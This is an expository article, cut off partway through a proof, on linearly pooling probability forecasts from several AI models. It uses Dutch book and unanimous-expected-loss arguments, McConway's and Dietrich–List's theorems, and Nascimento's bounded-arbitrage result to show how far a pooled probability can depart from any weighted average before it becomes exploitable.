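# Linear opinion pooling of AI forecasts: how far a pooled probability can depart from the average before it can be exploited

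## Probabilities as prices, and two ways a pool can lose money

Opinion pooling combines several sets of probabilities for the same questions into one set. Statisticians and philosophers developed its theory for panels of human experts, but it applies equally well to AI systems, where someone puts a question to several language models, a rule merges their answers into a single probability, and a person or program acts on the result. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, begins with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will disappear by 2030. With equal weights, the group's probability is 50%.

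A linear pool is any weighted average of this sort whose weights are never negative, sum to 1, and stay the same for every question. Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, traces the rule to work by Stone in 1961. Most of what follows uses a small example in which two AI models forecast an election that exactly one of three candidates must win.

| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
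|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Other weights give other linear pools. If model 1 has weight w, the pool is (0.1 + 0.7w, 0.8 − 0.7w, 0.1), so raising w moves probability from B to A and leaves C at 0.1. A combining rule that gives C any other probability is not a linear pool. Many rules fall outside the linear pools, some for good reasons. A rule's departure, written ε, is the distance from the pooled assessment (the probabilities the rule produces) to the nearest linear pool. It determines how much money an opponent could take from anyone who acts on the pooled assessment, though "take" needs a careful definition.

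### A probability as a price

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if candidate A wins and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.45 should value the ticket at 0.45, since that is its average payoff. At this price, the buyer gains 0.55 with probability 0.45 and loses 0.45 with probability 0.55, which averages to zero, so buying and selling are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form, in which a bet with stake S at probability q costs qS and nets the buyer S(1 − q) if the event happens and −qS if it does not. A negative stake stands for selling. Since either side is fair at the stated price, an opponent may choose which side to take.

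Decisions based on a forecasting model have the structure of bets, even though few people who consult one intend to bet. Suppose a firm can spend $400,000 now on preparations that will save it $1 million if A wins. Acting on the pooled probability of 0.45, it spends the money. In units of $1 million, it has paid 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if A wins. More generally, choosing one option over another means accepting the difference between their payoffs under each outcome, which is a bet on the outcomes.

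In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) applied this reading to statisticians who would never bet on their conclusions. Their statistician tests whether an unknown mean is 0 or 1, and always uses the 5% test, which wrongly rejects 0 five percent of the time. When the observation has a standard deviation of 1, preferring that test to a 10% test amounts to buying a ticket on "the mean is 0" at a price of 0.7217. When the standard deviation is 2, preferring it to a 1% test amounts to selling the same ticket at 0.6975. Scaled to one ticket each, the two trades together lose the statistician 0.0242 whichever value the mean has.

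The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses the limits of the betting argument in detail. A person can refuse to bet. There may be no opponent able to find the losing combination, and one who found it could reverse every bet and give the person a guaranteed gain instead. So the existence of a losing combination doesn't mean the person will lose money. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compute such losses for AI forecasts. They note that nobody can trade against those forecasts, and they treat the "profit" purely as a measure of inconsistency. This reading is safer. A losing combination of bets shows that the probabilities recommend a defective set of choices, and the size of the loss measures how bad the defect is.

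Treating probabilities as prices also gives a reason to pool. *Should we agree?* (2022) sets out an argument, due to Ryder and Gillies, that a group whose members bet separately at different prices can be guaranteed to lose money. In the election example, an opponent sells model 1 a ticket on A for 0.8 and buys the same ticket from model 2 for 0.1. The tickets cancel, so whoever funds both models loses 0.7 no matter who wins.

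### Coherence and sure loss

Using a single pooled price for each ticket removes that problem, but a careless pooling rule can create a new one. Suppose the operator believes that model 1 forecasts candidate A better and model 2 forecasts candidate B better, and so gives each model a weight of 0.8 on its stronger candidate. The pooled probabilities are then 0.66 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.1 for C, which sum to 1.42. An opponent sells the operator one ticket of each kind for 1.42 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the operator loses 0.42 whoever wins. A set of bets that are each acceptable at the stated probabilities but together lose money in every outcome is called a sure loss, or Dutch book.

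Stated probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with some probability distribution over the possible outcomes. This means that a total probability of 1 can be divided among the outcomes so that each event's stated probability equals the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that make it true. By Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem, stated probabilities for a finite set of events with known logical relations, when used as betting prices, admit no sure loss exactly when they are coherent.

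If the prices fit a distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average, so no such collection exists. Lehman and Kemeny each published this half of the theorem in 1955. The proof of the other half shows how an opponent can profit from each way of breaking the rules of probability. Suppose a system gives A and B 0.45 each but, when asked separately, gives "A or B" only 0.8. The opponent buys the "A or B" ticket for 0.8 and sells the two single tickets for a total of 0.9. The opponent keeps the 0.1 difference whatever happens, because they collect 1 and pay out 1 if A or B wins, and no ticket pays if C wins.

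Coherence is a weak requirement. Andrews and Sarkar note that one can check it without knowing how any event turned out, and that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Averaging preserves coherence, as Dragonevskiy (2026) remarks in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, because a weighted average of distributions is itself a distribution. Language models often give incoherent probabilities on related questions, which a later section discusses. Until then, we assume that every member's own probabilities are coherent.

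### A loss that every forecaster expects

Suppose a pooling rule takes the two election forecasts and returns one third for each candidate. These probabilities are coherent, so by de Finetti's theorem no opponent can lock in a profit against them. They are still flawed, because they rate a ticket on C as fair at a price of one third, while both models put C's chances at 0.1. A buyer at that price gains about 0.667 if C wins, so a loss is not certain, but the expected loss is about 0.233 under either model.

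A unanimous expected loss is the loss on a bet that is fair under the pooled probabilities but has a negative average payoff under every member's probabilities. The blog post *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) defends the linear pool on betting grounds, as a practical companion to an argument about accuracy. The accuracy argument is that when an aggregate is not a linear pool, there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate.

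No linear pool can suffer a unanimous expected loss, because the expected payoff of a bet under a weighted average of distributions is the same weighted average of the members' expected payoffs. If every member's expected payoff is negative, the pool's is too, so the pool does not rate the bet as fair. Elkin and Pettigrew put this in terms of choices. If every member expects option X to do better than option Y, a linear pool also ranks X above Y. Conversely, if a pooled assessment is not a linear pool, there is some bet that it rates as fair but that every member expects to lose money.

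The two kinds of loss can be very similar. Nascimento borrows an example in which two members give (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/3, 2/3, 0), while the pooled assessment is again one third for each outcome. Buying a ticket on the third outcome and selling one on each of the others at those prices loses 2/3 if the first or second outcome occurs and gains 4/3 if the third does. Both members give the third outcome no chance, so the loss is certain under either forecast. It is still not a sure loss in de Finetti's sense, which requires a loss in every possible outcome, including those that no forecaster believes in.

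This definition counts a loss only when every member expects it. When the equal-weight pool buys a ticket on A at 0.45, model 2 expects to lose 0.35, but model 1 expects to gain 0.35. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a stricter standard, No Regrets, which forbids any trade that even one member expects to lose on. A group that followed it would pay at most 0.1 for the ticket on A and sell it for no less than 0.8. When the members disagree, no single probability can serve as both the buying and the selling price, so the group has to quote a range of prices or stay out of the market between those limits. If the group must act on one number, some member will nearly always object to a trade, and about the most one can ask is that the members not all object to the same trade.

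The definition also assumes a single shared scale of payoffs. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends, Jasper and Kamal, who do not know whether a film called *Ocean* is a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper hopes for a documentary and thinks one 75% likely, while Kamal hopes for a heist movie and thinks that 75% likely. Each man values seeing the kind he prefers at 3 and the other kind at −5, so each expects a value of 1 from going. If their probabilities are averaged to one half, going has an expected value of −1 on either man's tastes, so acting on the linear pool would mean staying home even though both prefer to go. This conflict does not arise when the members supply only probabilities and the payoffs belong to the person who acts, as is usual with AI forecasters.

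### Putting a size on the loss

If an opponent can exploit a set of prices, doubling every stake doubles the loss. Without a limit on stakes, the loss can therefore grow indefinitely, whether the prices contain a rounding error or a large mistake. Schervish and colleagues start from this problem. To measure the defect in the prices, they divide the loss by some measure of how much the opponent bet.

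In a simple example, a bookmaker will pay 0.6 for a ticket on an event and 0.6 for a ticket on its opposite. Buying one of each costs the bookmaker 1.2, and the pair pays exactly 1, so the bookmaker loses 0.2. The loss rate is 0.2 relative to the largest single stake, which is 1, and 0.1 relative to the total stake, which is 2. Both figures are valid because they use different caps on the stakes, and both caps appear in the literature on pooling and on AI forecasts.

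De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, compare the two ways of losing money and show that each corresponds to a different distance measure.

| Cap on the bets | Matching distance | Prices of 0.6 and 0.6 | One third each in the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stake between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute differences | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| Absolute stakes total at most 1 | Largest single difference | 0.1 | 0.233 |

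The third column measures a sure loss as the distance from the stated prices to the nearest coherent ones, 0.5 and 0.5. The fourth column measures a unanimous expected loss as the distance from the pooled assessment to the nearest linear pool, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Under the first cap, the opponent sells the pool a ticket on C and buys one on A and one on B. The pool's expected loss on the C ticket is 0.233 by either model's probabilities. The pool collects 0.667 for the other two tickets against an expected payout of 0.9, which adds another expected loss of 0.233. Under the second cap, the opponent puts the whole stake on C. It is a theorem that the loss on the worst bet always matches the distance in this way, and a later section proves it for pools.

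Under the first convention, the distance between two full distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they have no outcome in common. The two election models are 1.4 apart. Nascimento uses this convention for pools, and the departure ε is measured this way unless another measure is named. Andrews and Sarkar use the second convention for language models. Small differences across many outcomes can add up to a large distance under the first convention but not under the second, which counts only the largest difference. Under either cap, the opponent must be free to choose fractional stakes. De Bona and Finger show that if stakes could only be −1, 0 or 1, some incoherent sets of prices would not produce a sure loss.

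### A single yes-or-no question

In the simpler case of a single question, the linear pools are all the probabilities from the lowest forecast to the highest. If three models give an event probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, a weighted average can take any value from 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the weights, but none outside that range. Elkin and Pettigrew use the name Boundedness for the requirement that a pooled probability stay between the lowest and highest forecasts.

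When the pooled probability is inside the interval, the pool's side of the trade has a positive expected gain under at least one member's forecast, whichever side the opponent takes. At a pooled 0.87, a buyer's expected gain is 0.03 under the forecast of 0.90, and a seller's is 0.07 under the forecast of 0.80.

If the pool is instead at 0.95, someone who buys the ticket at that price overpays by 0.05 according to the most confident of the three models, and by 0.10 and 0.15 according to the other two. All three forecasts therefore imply a loss of at least 0.05, which is the gap between 0.95 and the top of the interval. (An opponent who also trades the ticket on "no", which the pool must price at 0.05, gains another 0.05, and the total of 0.10 is the departure in summed differences.) Selling the ticket at 0.95 would be profitable by all three forecasts. Elkin and Pettigrew observe that, in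 general, when a pool is outside the range, every member's forecast favors the same side of the trade. The pool is exploitable because its price treats both sides as fair, so the opponent can choose the better one. The models may have separate evidence that together justifies more confidence than any one of them shows, but this can't be determined from the prices alone.

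## Why combining forecasts question by question must be linear to stay coherent

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a governor who must decide whether to evacuate Miami when three weather models put the chance of a direct hurricane hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The average is 35% and the median is 25%. Averaging the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and converting the result back to a probability gives about 31%. All three answers are coherent, because each rule's probabilities for "hit" and "no hit" sum to 1, and bets priced at those probabilities can't be combined to guarantee a loss.

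For a single yes-or-no question, then, coherence gives no reason to prefer one pooling rule to another. It does when an operator applies the same rule to several related questions and pools each one without looking at the others.

### Sure losses from other rules

In the election example, model 1's odds on candidate A are 4 to 1 and model 2's are 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives pooled odds of √(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, which is a probability of 0.4. Candidate B also gets 0.4, and C keeps the 0.1 that both models give it. These probabilities total 0.9, so an opponent who buys all three tickets at these prices pays 0.9, collects 1 whoever wins, and gains 0.1.

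| Rule, applied to each ticket separately | Forecasts for A, B and C | Pooled prices | Total | Opponent's certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Median | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Median | (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
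| Squared odds | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.155, 0.059 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

The two median rows show that the prices can total more or less than 1. When they total 1.5, the opponent sells the tickets instead of buying them.

Squaring the odds is a form of extremizing, which pushes a probability away from one half and sometimes improves accuracy, as a later section discusses. It causes a sure loss even with a single forecaster or a panel that agrees completely. The loss can grow with the number of outcomes. If ten outcomes are equally likely, each has odds of 1/9. Squaring gives odds of 1/81, so each ticket costs 1/82. All ten cost about 0.12 and are certain to pay 1.

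An operator can make the prices coherent by dividing each one by their total. But the price of A then depends on the models' forecasts for B and C, so the operator is no longer pooling question by question. The rescaled prices can also still give the operator an expected loss under every model's forecasts. The next section measures this loss.

### The conditions

Stone's 1961 paper on the weighted average dealt with groups whose members agree on the payoffs but not on the probabilities. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that the weighted average is the only rule that meets a few simple conditions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, state these conditions using McConway's names for them. Below, P₁, …, Pₙ are the members' distributions and T is the pooled distribution.

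| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak setwise function property | The pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, by a formula that may differ between events | T(A) = h_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) |
| Strong setwise function property | The same, with one formula for all events | T(A) = h(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) |
| Marginalization | Merging outcomes and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then merging | For any coarser set of events S, the pool of P₁, …, Pₙ restricted to S equals T restricted to S |
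| Zero preservation | An event that every member rules out stays ruled out | If Pᵢ(A) = 0 for every i, then T(A) = 0 |
| Unanimity preservation | If all members give the same distribution, the pool returns it | If Pᵢ = P for every i, then T = P |

McConway proved that marginalization is equivalent to the weak setwise property. Marginalization implies the weak property because merging all outcomes into "A" and "not A" leaves only each forecast's probability for A, so for a given A, the pooled probability can depend only on those probabilities. McConway also proved that adding zero preservation gives the strong setwise property and that, with at least three outcomes, the rules with the strong property are exactly the linear pools.

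In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) call the weak setwise property "independence" and give practical reasons to want it. Pooling one issue at a time takes less information and computation than using a rule that depends on all the issues. It also prevents whoever sets the questions from manipulating the pooled probability of one event by adding or removing others.

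### The proof

The core step, which follows Dietrich and List's version, uses only the election's three outcomes and the fact that the prices of A, B and C must sum to 1. Let h be the single formula, let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) list the members' probabilities for A, and let y list their probabilities for B. Their probabilities for C are 1 − x − y, where 1 stands for a list of ones. Likewise, 0 stands for a list of zeros.

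1. **An event that everyone rules out gets a price of zero.** Suppose every member is certain of A. Coherence requires h(1) + h(0) + h(0) = 1 for the three candidates. The rule also prices the ticket "B or C" at h(0), and that ticket and the ticket on A must together cost 1, so h(1) + h(0) = 1. Subtracting gives h(0) = 0.

2. **The formula is additive.** For the original forecasts, h(x) + h(y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1. Now suppose every member moves all of B's probability to A and leaves C alone. The prices must still sum to 1, so h(x + y) + h(0) + h(1 − x − y) = 1. Since h(0) = 0, subtracting one equation from the other leaves h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y), which is Cauchy's additive equation.

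3. **Each member contributes separately.** Write hᵢ(t) for the price when member i gives the event probability t and everyone else gives it zero. Applying additivity repeatedly gives h(x₁, …, xₙ) = h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ). With two models, for example, h(0.8, 0.1) = h(0.8, 0) + h(0, 0.1).

4. **Each contribution is proportional to the member's probability.** Let wᵢ = hᵢ(1). Adding m copies of hᵢ(1/m) gives wᵢ, so hᵢ(1/m) = wᵢ/m, and therefore hᵢ(k/m) = wᵢk/m for every fraction k/m. Prices are never negative, so by additivity hᵢ never falls as its argument rises. Any number t lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and this forces hᵢ(t) = wᵢt.

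5. **The weights are those of an average.** They are non-negative because prices are. They sum to h(1), which equals 1 by step 1.

So h(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which is a linear pool.

Step 1 needs the compound question "B or C". If a rule ignored the models and priced every candidate at one third, the three ticket prices would always sum to 1. The rule would fail only when it also priced "B or C" at one third instead of two thirds. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) give the same counterexample for continuous quantities in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, with a flat density in place of the one-third rule.

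Step 2 needs a third outcome, so that probability can move from B to A while C stays fixed. With two outcomes, the only constraint is h(x) + h(1 − x) = 1, which the median, the log-odds average and squared odds all satisfy.

The proof also assumes that the rule must stay coherent whatever forecasts the members give. A non-linear rule can be coherent for some forecasts, as the median is whenever the members all agree. An operator who uses the median relies on the members never disagreeing in a way that makes it incoherent.

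The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Koliander and colleagues note that the weights must be equal if swapping two members' forecasts must never change the result. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) derives linearity from a different requirement. Under suitable unanimity assumptions, pooling must be linear if pooling and learning an event give the same result in either order whenever all experts gave that event the same probability.

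### Why the weights cannot vary by question

Zero preservation rules out averaging with different weights for different questions, as in the earlier example that gave each model a weight of 0.8 on its stronger candidate and lost 0.42. Let h_A, h_B and h_C be separate formulas for the three candidates. If every member gives B zero and the members give A the probabilities x, then h_A(x) + h_C(1 − x) = 1. If every member gives A zero and the members give B the probabilities x, then h_B(x) + h_C(1 − x) = 1. So h_A and h_B are the same formula, and the same argument covers any other pair.

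This matters for systems that learn when to trust each model. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes a mechanism in which each language model submits a forecast and a wager, and the wagers serve as weights. A model that expects to beat the others on a question therefore counts for more on that question. Within one multiple-choice question, the same weights apply to every answer, so the probabilities sum to 1. The method also does not harm coherence across logically unrelated exam questions. But if an operator used it separately on "Will A win?", "Will B win?" and "Will C win?", the weights could differ between questions, and the three probabilities could sum to 1.42.

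### The logarithmic pool fails marginalization

Luo and colleagues also consider the logarithmic pool, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 1. The election example shows that they are wrong to write that it "satisfies marginalization consistency".

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes marginalization as getting the same probability for an event whether one pools first and then adds up the outcomes, or adds up each member's outcomes first and then pools. Logarithmic pooling does not have this property. Suppose two models' probabilities for A, B and C are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.283, 0.283 and 0.1, which total 0.666, so C has a probability of 0.150 after rescaling. If the operator first merges A and B into "someone other than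 C", both forecasts become (0.9, 0.1), and the logarithmic pool gives C a probability of 0.1.

McConway's theorem implies the same thing without any arithmetic, since a rule that has the marginalization property and preserves zeros must be linear. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) correctly states that linear pooling has the marginalization property and logarithmic pooling lacks it. However, logarithmic pooling commutes with updating on shared evidence, which linear pooling does not. A later section discusses this tradeoff.

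Whoever words the question can raise C's pooled probability from 0.10 to 0.150 by listing the other candidates separately, even though no model's forecast has changed. Dietrich and List warn about this kind of manipulation.

### Dropping zero preservation

Genest asked what remains if a rule keeps marginalization but need not preserve zeros. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that the rule must then have the form

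T = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ + (1 − w₁ − … − wₙ)Q,

where Q is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the forecasts. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the weights of any subset of members must also sum to a number between −1 and 1.

The extra term lets the operator add their own opinion. Suppose Q gives each candidate a probability of one third, and the operator puts half the weight on Q and a quarter on each model. The pooled forecast is (0.392, 0.392, 0.217). It is coherent, but both models give C a probability of 0.1, so anyone who buys C at the pooled price of 0.217 has an expected loss of 0.117 under either model.

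The negative weights are possible. With one model, a weight of −0.5 and the same Q, each candidate's pooled probability is 0.5 − 0.5P. If the model is certain that A will win, the pool gives A a probability of zero and the other two candidates one half each. Koliander and colleagues prove that negative weights cannot arise for continuous quantities, because a member can always concentrate its forecast on a range where Q has almost no probability, and a negative weight would then push the pooled probability there below zero.

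Requiring the formula to preserve unanimity reduces it to the ordinary linear pool. If every member gives the same distribution P, the formula must return P, whatever P is, so the members' weights must sum to 1 and Q gets no weight. None of the weights can be negative, because the others would then sum to more than 1, violating Genest's bound.

### Questions that leave out "and" and "or"

The classic theorems assume that the operator wants a probability for every combination of events, but real lists of questions are shorter. Dietrich and List point out that someone may want probabilities for a blizzard and for an interest-rate rise, but not for "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". They therefore allow any list of questions that includes the negation of each event, and ask for which lists a rule must still be linear.

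If the questions have no logical connection, any prices between 0 and 1 are coherent as long as "yes" and "no" sum to 1 on each question, because treating the events as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives a full distribution. An operator can then pool forecasts using medians, log-odds or squared odds, or even a different rule for each question, and no opponent can lock in a profit.

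Questions about a series of deadlines restrict the pooling rule almost as little. An event that happens by June has also happened by December, so the only constraint is that a later deadline gets at least as much probability as an earlier one. Any rule satisfies this if it never lowers the pooled probability when the members raise theirs. Suppose A is "by June", B is "between June and December" and C is "later or never", and the two models give them the same probabilities as in the election example. The log-odds average gives 0.4 for "by June" and 0.9 for "by December", which is coherent. But if the operator adds the question "between June and December?", the same rule gives 0.4, and a sure loss is possible again. The opponent can buy "by June" and "between June and December" for 0.8 in total, sell "by December" for 0.9, and keep 0.1 whatever happens.

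A list can also force linearity without containing any "and" or "or". Dietrich and List give the example of an expert panel that considers three claims:

- Atmospheric carbon dioxide is above a certain threshold.
- Carbon dioxide above that threshold would make Arctic summers ice-free.
- Arctic summers are not ice-free.

If any two of three claims can be true together, but not all three, the probabilities in a coherent forecast total at most 2. Three models might give the claims probabilities of (0.9, 0.9, 0.2), (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.9). Each forecast totals exactly 2 and is coherent, but the median for each claim is 0.9, so the medians total 2.7. An opponent can sell the operator three tickets at these prices, each paying 1 if its claim is true. The opponent collects 2.7 and pays out at most 2, so gains at least 0.7 whatever happens.

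Dietrich and List's theorems assume that the pool works question by question and respects some kind of agreement among the members. The more kinds of agreement it must respect, the fewer logical links between the questions are needed to make it linear.

| Agreement the pool must respect | Lists of questions that force a linear pool |
|---|---|
| Every member is certain of an event on the list | Lists in which chains of implication, aided by other events on the list, connect every event to every other, and which include three or more mutually exclusive events that cover all cases |
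| Every member could be certain of some events on the list given others | Lists with three or more events that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were left out |
| Every member could be certain of some combination of events | Any list of three or more questions that is not a single chain |

An election with three or more candidates meets the condition in the top row. The climate claims and pairwise rankings meet the one in the middle row. For example, if judges give probabilities that x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, those three claims cannot all hold, so a question-by-question rule that respects the middle row's kind of agreement must be an average. Dietrich and List contrast this with yes-or-no verdicts, where matching conditions lead to a dictatorship, as in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. A pooled probability can be a compromise between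 judges, but a pooled verdict has to be zero or one, and a weighted average of zeros and ones is guaranteed to be zero or one only if a single judge has all the weight.

The bottom row covers even unrelated questions. This is consistent with the freedom described above, because a pool can avoid a guaranteed loss and still offer trades that have an expected loss under every model. Suppose the probabilities of a blizzard, a rate rise and the passage of a bill are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) under one model and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) under another. The log-odds average again gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. An opponent who buys all three tickets for 0.9 may now lose everything, because it is possible that none of the events will happen. But the expected payout of the three tickets is the sum of their probabilities, which is 1 under either model however the events are correlated, so the operator has an expected loss of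 0.1. Dietrich and List's strongest requirement also rules out these prices, because each model's probabilities are compatible with certainty that exactly one of the three events will happen, while pooled prices totalling 0.9 are not.

### Pooling the premises first

Many critics of question-by-question pooling object to applying it to compound events. Dietrich and List (2014) observe in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* that, to judge the chance of "rain or heat", one naturally considers the chance of rain, the chance of heat and how the two are correlated. A rule that uses only the members' probabilities for "rain or heat" ignores that information. Their premise-based approach pools question by question only on a chosen set of basic events, the premises, and then derives the other probabilities. For example, the group could derive the chance of "rain or heat" from the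 pooled chances of rain and heat and an estimate of their correlation. If the premises are logically linked in the ways described above, the pool must still be linear on them, but it need not be linear on other events.

This freedom helps with a known defect of averaging, which can make events correlated even when every model treats them as independent. Suppose model 1 gives rain and heat probabilities of 0.9 each, model 2 gives them 0.1 each, and both models treat the two as independent. Their probabilities for "rain and heat" are then 0.81 and 0.01. Averaging gives 0.5 for rain, 0.5 for heat and 0.41 for both, whereas independence would require 0.25. Genest proved that any pooling rule that has marginalization and always preserves independence must either copy one model or ignore them all. The premise-based approach can pool rain and heat at 0.5 each and then set the probability of both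 to 0.25.

Under that choice, "rain without heat" has a probability of 0.25, but both models put it at 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1 for model 1 and 0.1 × 0.9 for model 2). Anyone who buys the ticket at 0.25 therefore has an expected loss of 0.16 by either forecast. Dietrich and List argue that a consensus on a compound event may be spurious if the members do not agree on its basis. Here the models reach 0.09 from opposite forecasts, since model 1 gives a low probability to the absence of heat and model 2 gives a low probability to rain. Whether to disregard such a consensus is a matter of judgment, but an operator who does so accepts a bet with an expected loss under every model in the pool.

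### What fixed weights cannot use

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues directly against marginalization. In its example, a man asks two political scientists he has never met whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question may show that one of them is not worth listening to about the residence either, in which case the right weights are 1 and 0. But a pool with fixed weights and the marginalization property gives the same answer about the residence whether or not he asks the second question.

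The objection is sound, and it applies to AI forecasters, because an absurd answer to one question is often the best available warning about the next. But it is an objection to fixing the weights in advance, not to averaging. An operator can read all the answers, choose weights based on them, and use the same weights for every question. Koliander and colleagues discuss adaptive weights of this kind. The resulting rule violates the setwise conditions, because the pooled probability of one event depends on forecasts for other events. But for any given set of forecasts, it still takes a weighted average with the same weights for every question, so it is as safe as any linear pool from both kinds of loss.

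## How large a departure allows how large a loss

The theorems so far concern pooling rules, which must behave well for any set of forecasts. An operator often needs only to assess the probabilities that a rule has produced from one set of forecasts, before someone acts on them. The operator can use betting arguments to do this without considering how the rule would have treated other forecasts.

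### The exact case

Richard Pettigrew's blog post *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* represents a forecast as a list of numbers, one for each proposition, and a set of bets as a list of stakes. If the pooled assessment is T = (T₁, …, T_M) and the stakes are S = (S₁, …, S_M), the fair price of the whole set under T is S·T = S₁T₁ + … + S_M T_M. Under member i's forecast Pᵢ, its expected payout is S·Pᵢ. Pettigrew claims that whenever T is not a linear pool, some stakes make S·T greater than S·Pᵢ for every member. Anyone who pays the pooled price for those bets then has an expected loss under every member's forecast.

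The proof treats forecasts as points in space. The linear pools of two forecasts form the line segment between them. The linear pools of a larger panel form a convex region, meaning one that contains the segment between any two of its points.

1. **Choose the stakes.** Let L be the linear pool nearest to T in ordinary straight-line distance, and set S = T − L. The opponent therefore sells tickets that T prices above L and buys tickets that T prices below L.

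2. **Compare L with any other linear pool K.** The product S·(K − L) cannot be positive. After moving a fraction t of the way from L towards K, the squared distance to T is |S|² − 2t S·(K − L) + t²|K − L|². If S·(K − L) were positive, a small step would reduce the distance, and L would not be the nearest linear pool.

3. **Apply this to the members.** Each member's forecast is itself a linear pool, with all the weight on one member. So S·Pᵢ ≤ S·L = S·T − |S|². The expected loss is at least |S|² under every forecast, and |S|² is positive because T differs from L.

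The flat surface through L perpendicular to S, called a separating hyperplane, has T on one side and no member's forecast on that side.

In the election example, suppose the pooled assessment is one third for each candidate. The nearest linear pool is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), so the stakes are proportional to (−1, −1, 2). At the pooled prices, the operator sells one ticket on A and one on B for a total of 2/3 and spends it all on two tickets on C. The expected payout is −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7 under either model.

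Because this loss is positive, the opponent can also pay the operator enough to make the trade attractive. With a payment of 0.3, the trade has an expected gain of 0.3 under the pooled assessment and an expected loss of 0.4 under either model. An operator who follows the pool would then choose the trade, even though it is worse than doing nothing under both forecasts.

The argument covers only choices between two options, as Pettigrew acknowledged in reply to a reader's comment. Suppose the operator can have a ticket on A, a ticket on B or a certain 0.6. The ticket on A is the best option under model 1's forecast, with an expected value of 0.8, and the ticket on B is the best under model 2's. Under the equal-weight pool, each ticket has an expected value of 0.45, so the best option is the certain 0.6, which is not the best under either model's forecast. Choosing it is not a unanimous expected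 loss, because neither ticket is better than 0.6 under both forecasts.

The same geometry supports the accuracy argument mentioned earlier. *On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew, 2016) describes three climate scientists who give probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 that sea level will rise by more than 20 cm between 2016 and 2030. If the group's probability is 0.1, there is a linear pool that all three expect to be more accurate. One measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared gaps between probability and truth (1 or 0) for the claim and its negation.

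| Scientist's own probability | Expected inaccuracy of a pooled 0.1 | Expected inaccuracy of a pooled 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

With this measure, moving from T to the nearest linear pool L improves expected accuracy by at least |T − L|² under every member's forecast. The nearest-point argument therefore proves both results. Pettigrew's theorem also covers other measures of inaccuracy if they vary continuously, add up across propositions, and make every forecaster expect their own probabilities to score best.

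### The size of the worst bet

The exact result doesn't distinguish large errors from small ones. If rounding turned the election pool into (0.4495, 0.4495, 0.101), it would fail Pettigrew's test, just as one third each does. Nascimento's bounded-arbitrage theorem measures the failure. It concerns bets that pay between −1 and 1 in every outcome. For a finite list of outcomes and any ε of zero or more, two statements are equivalent:

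- The pooled assessment equals some linear pool plus an error whose absolute values sum to at most ε.
- For every bet f with payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected payoff under the pooled assessment exceeds the highest expected payoff under any member's forecast by at most ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies the first statement is the departure, and the smallest ε that satisfies the second is the expected loss on the worst bet, calculated with the forecast most favorable to that bet. By the theorem, these two numbers are equal.

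The proof for finitely many outcomes and members has four steps. Let L(w) be the linear pool with weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ).

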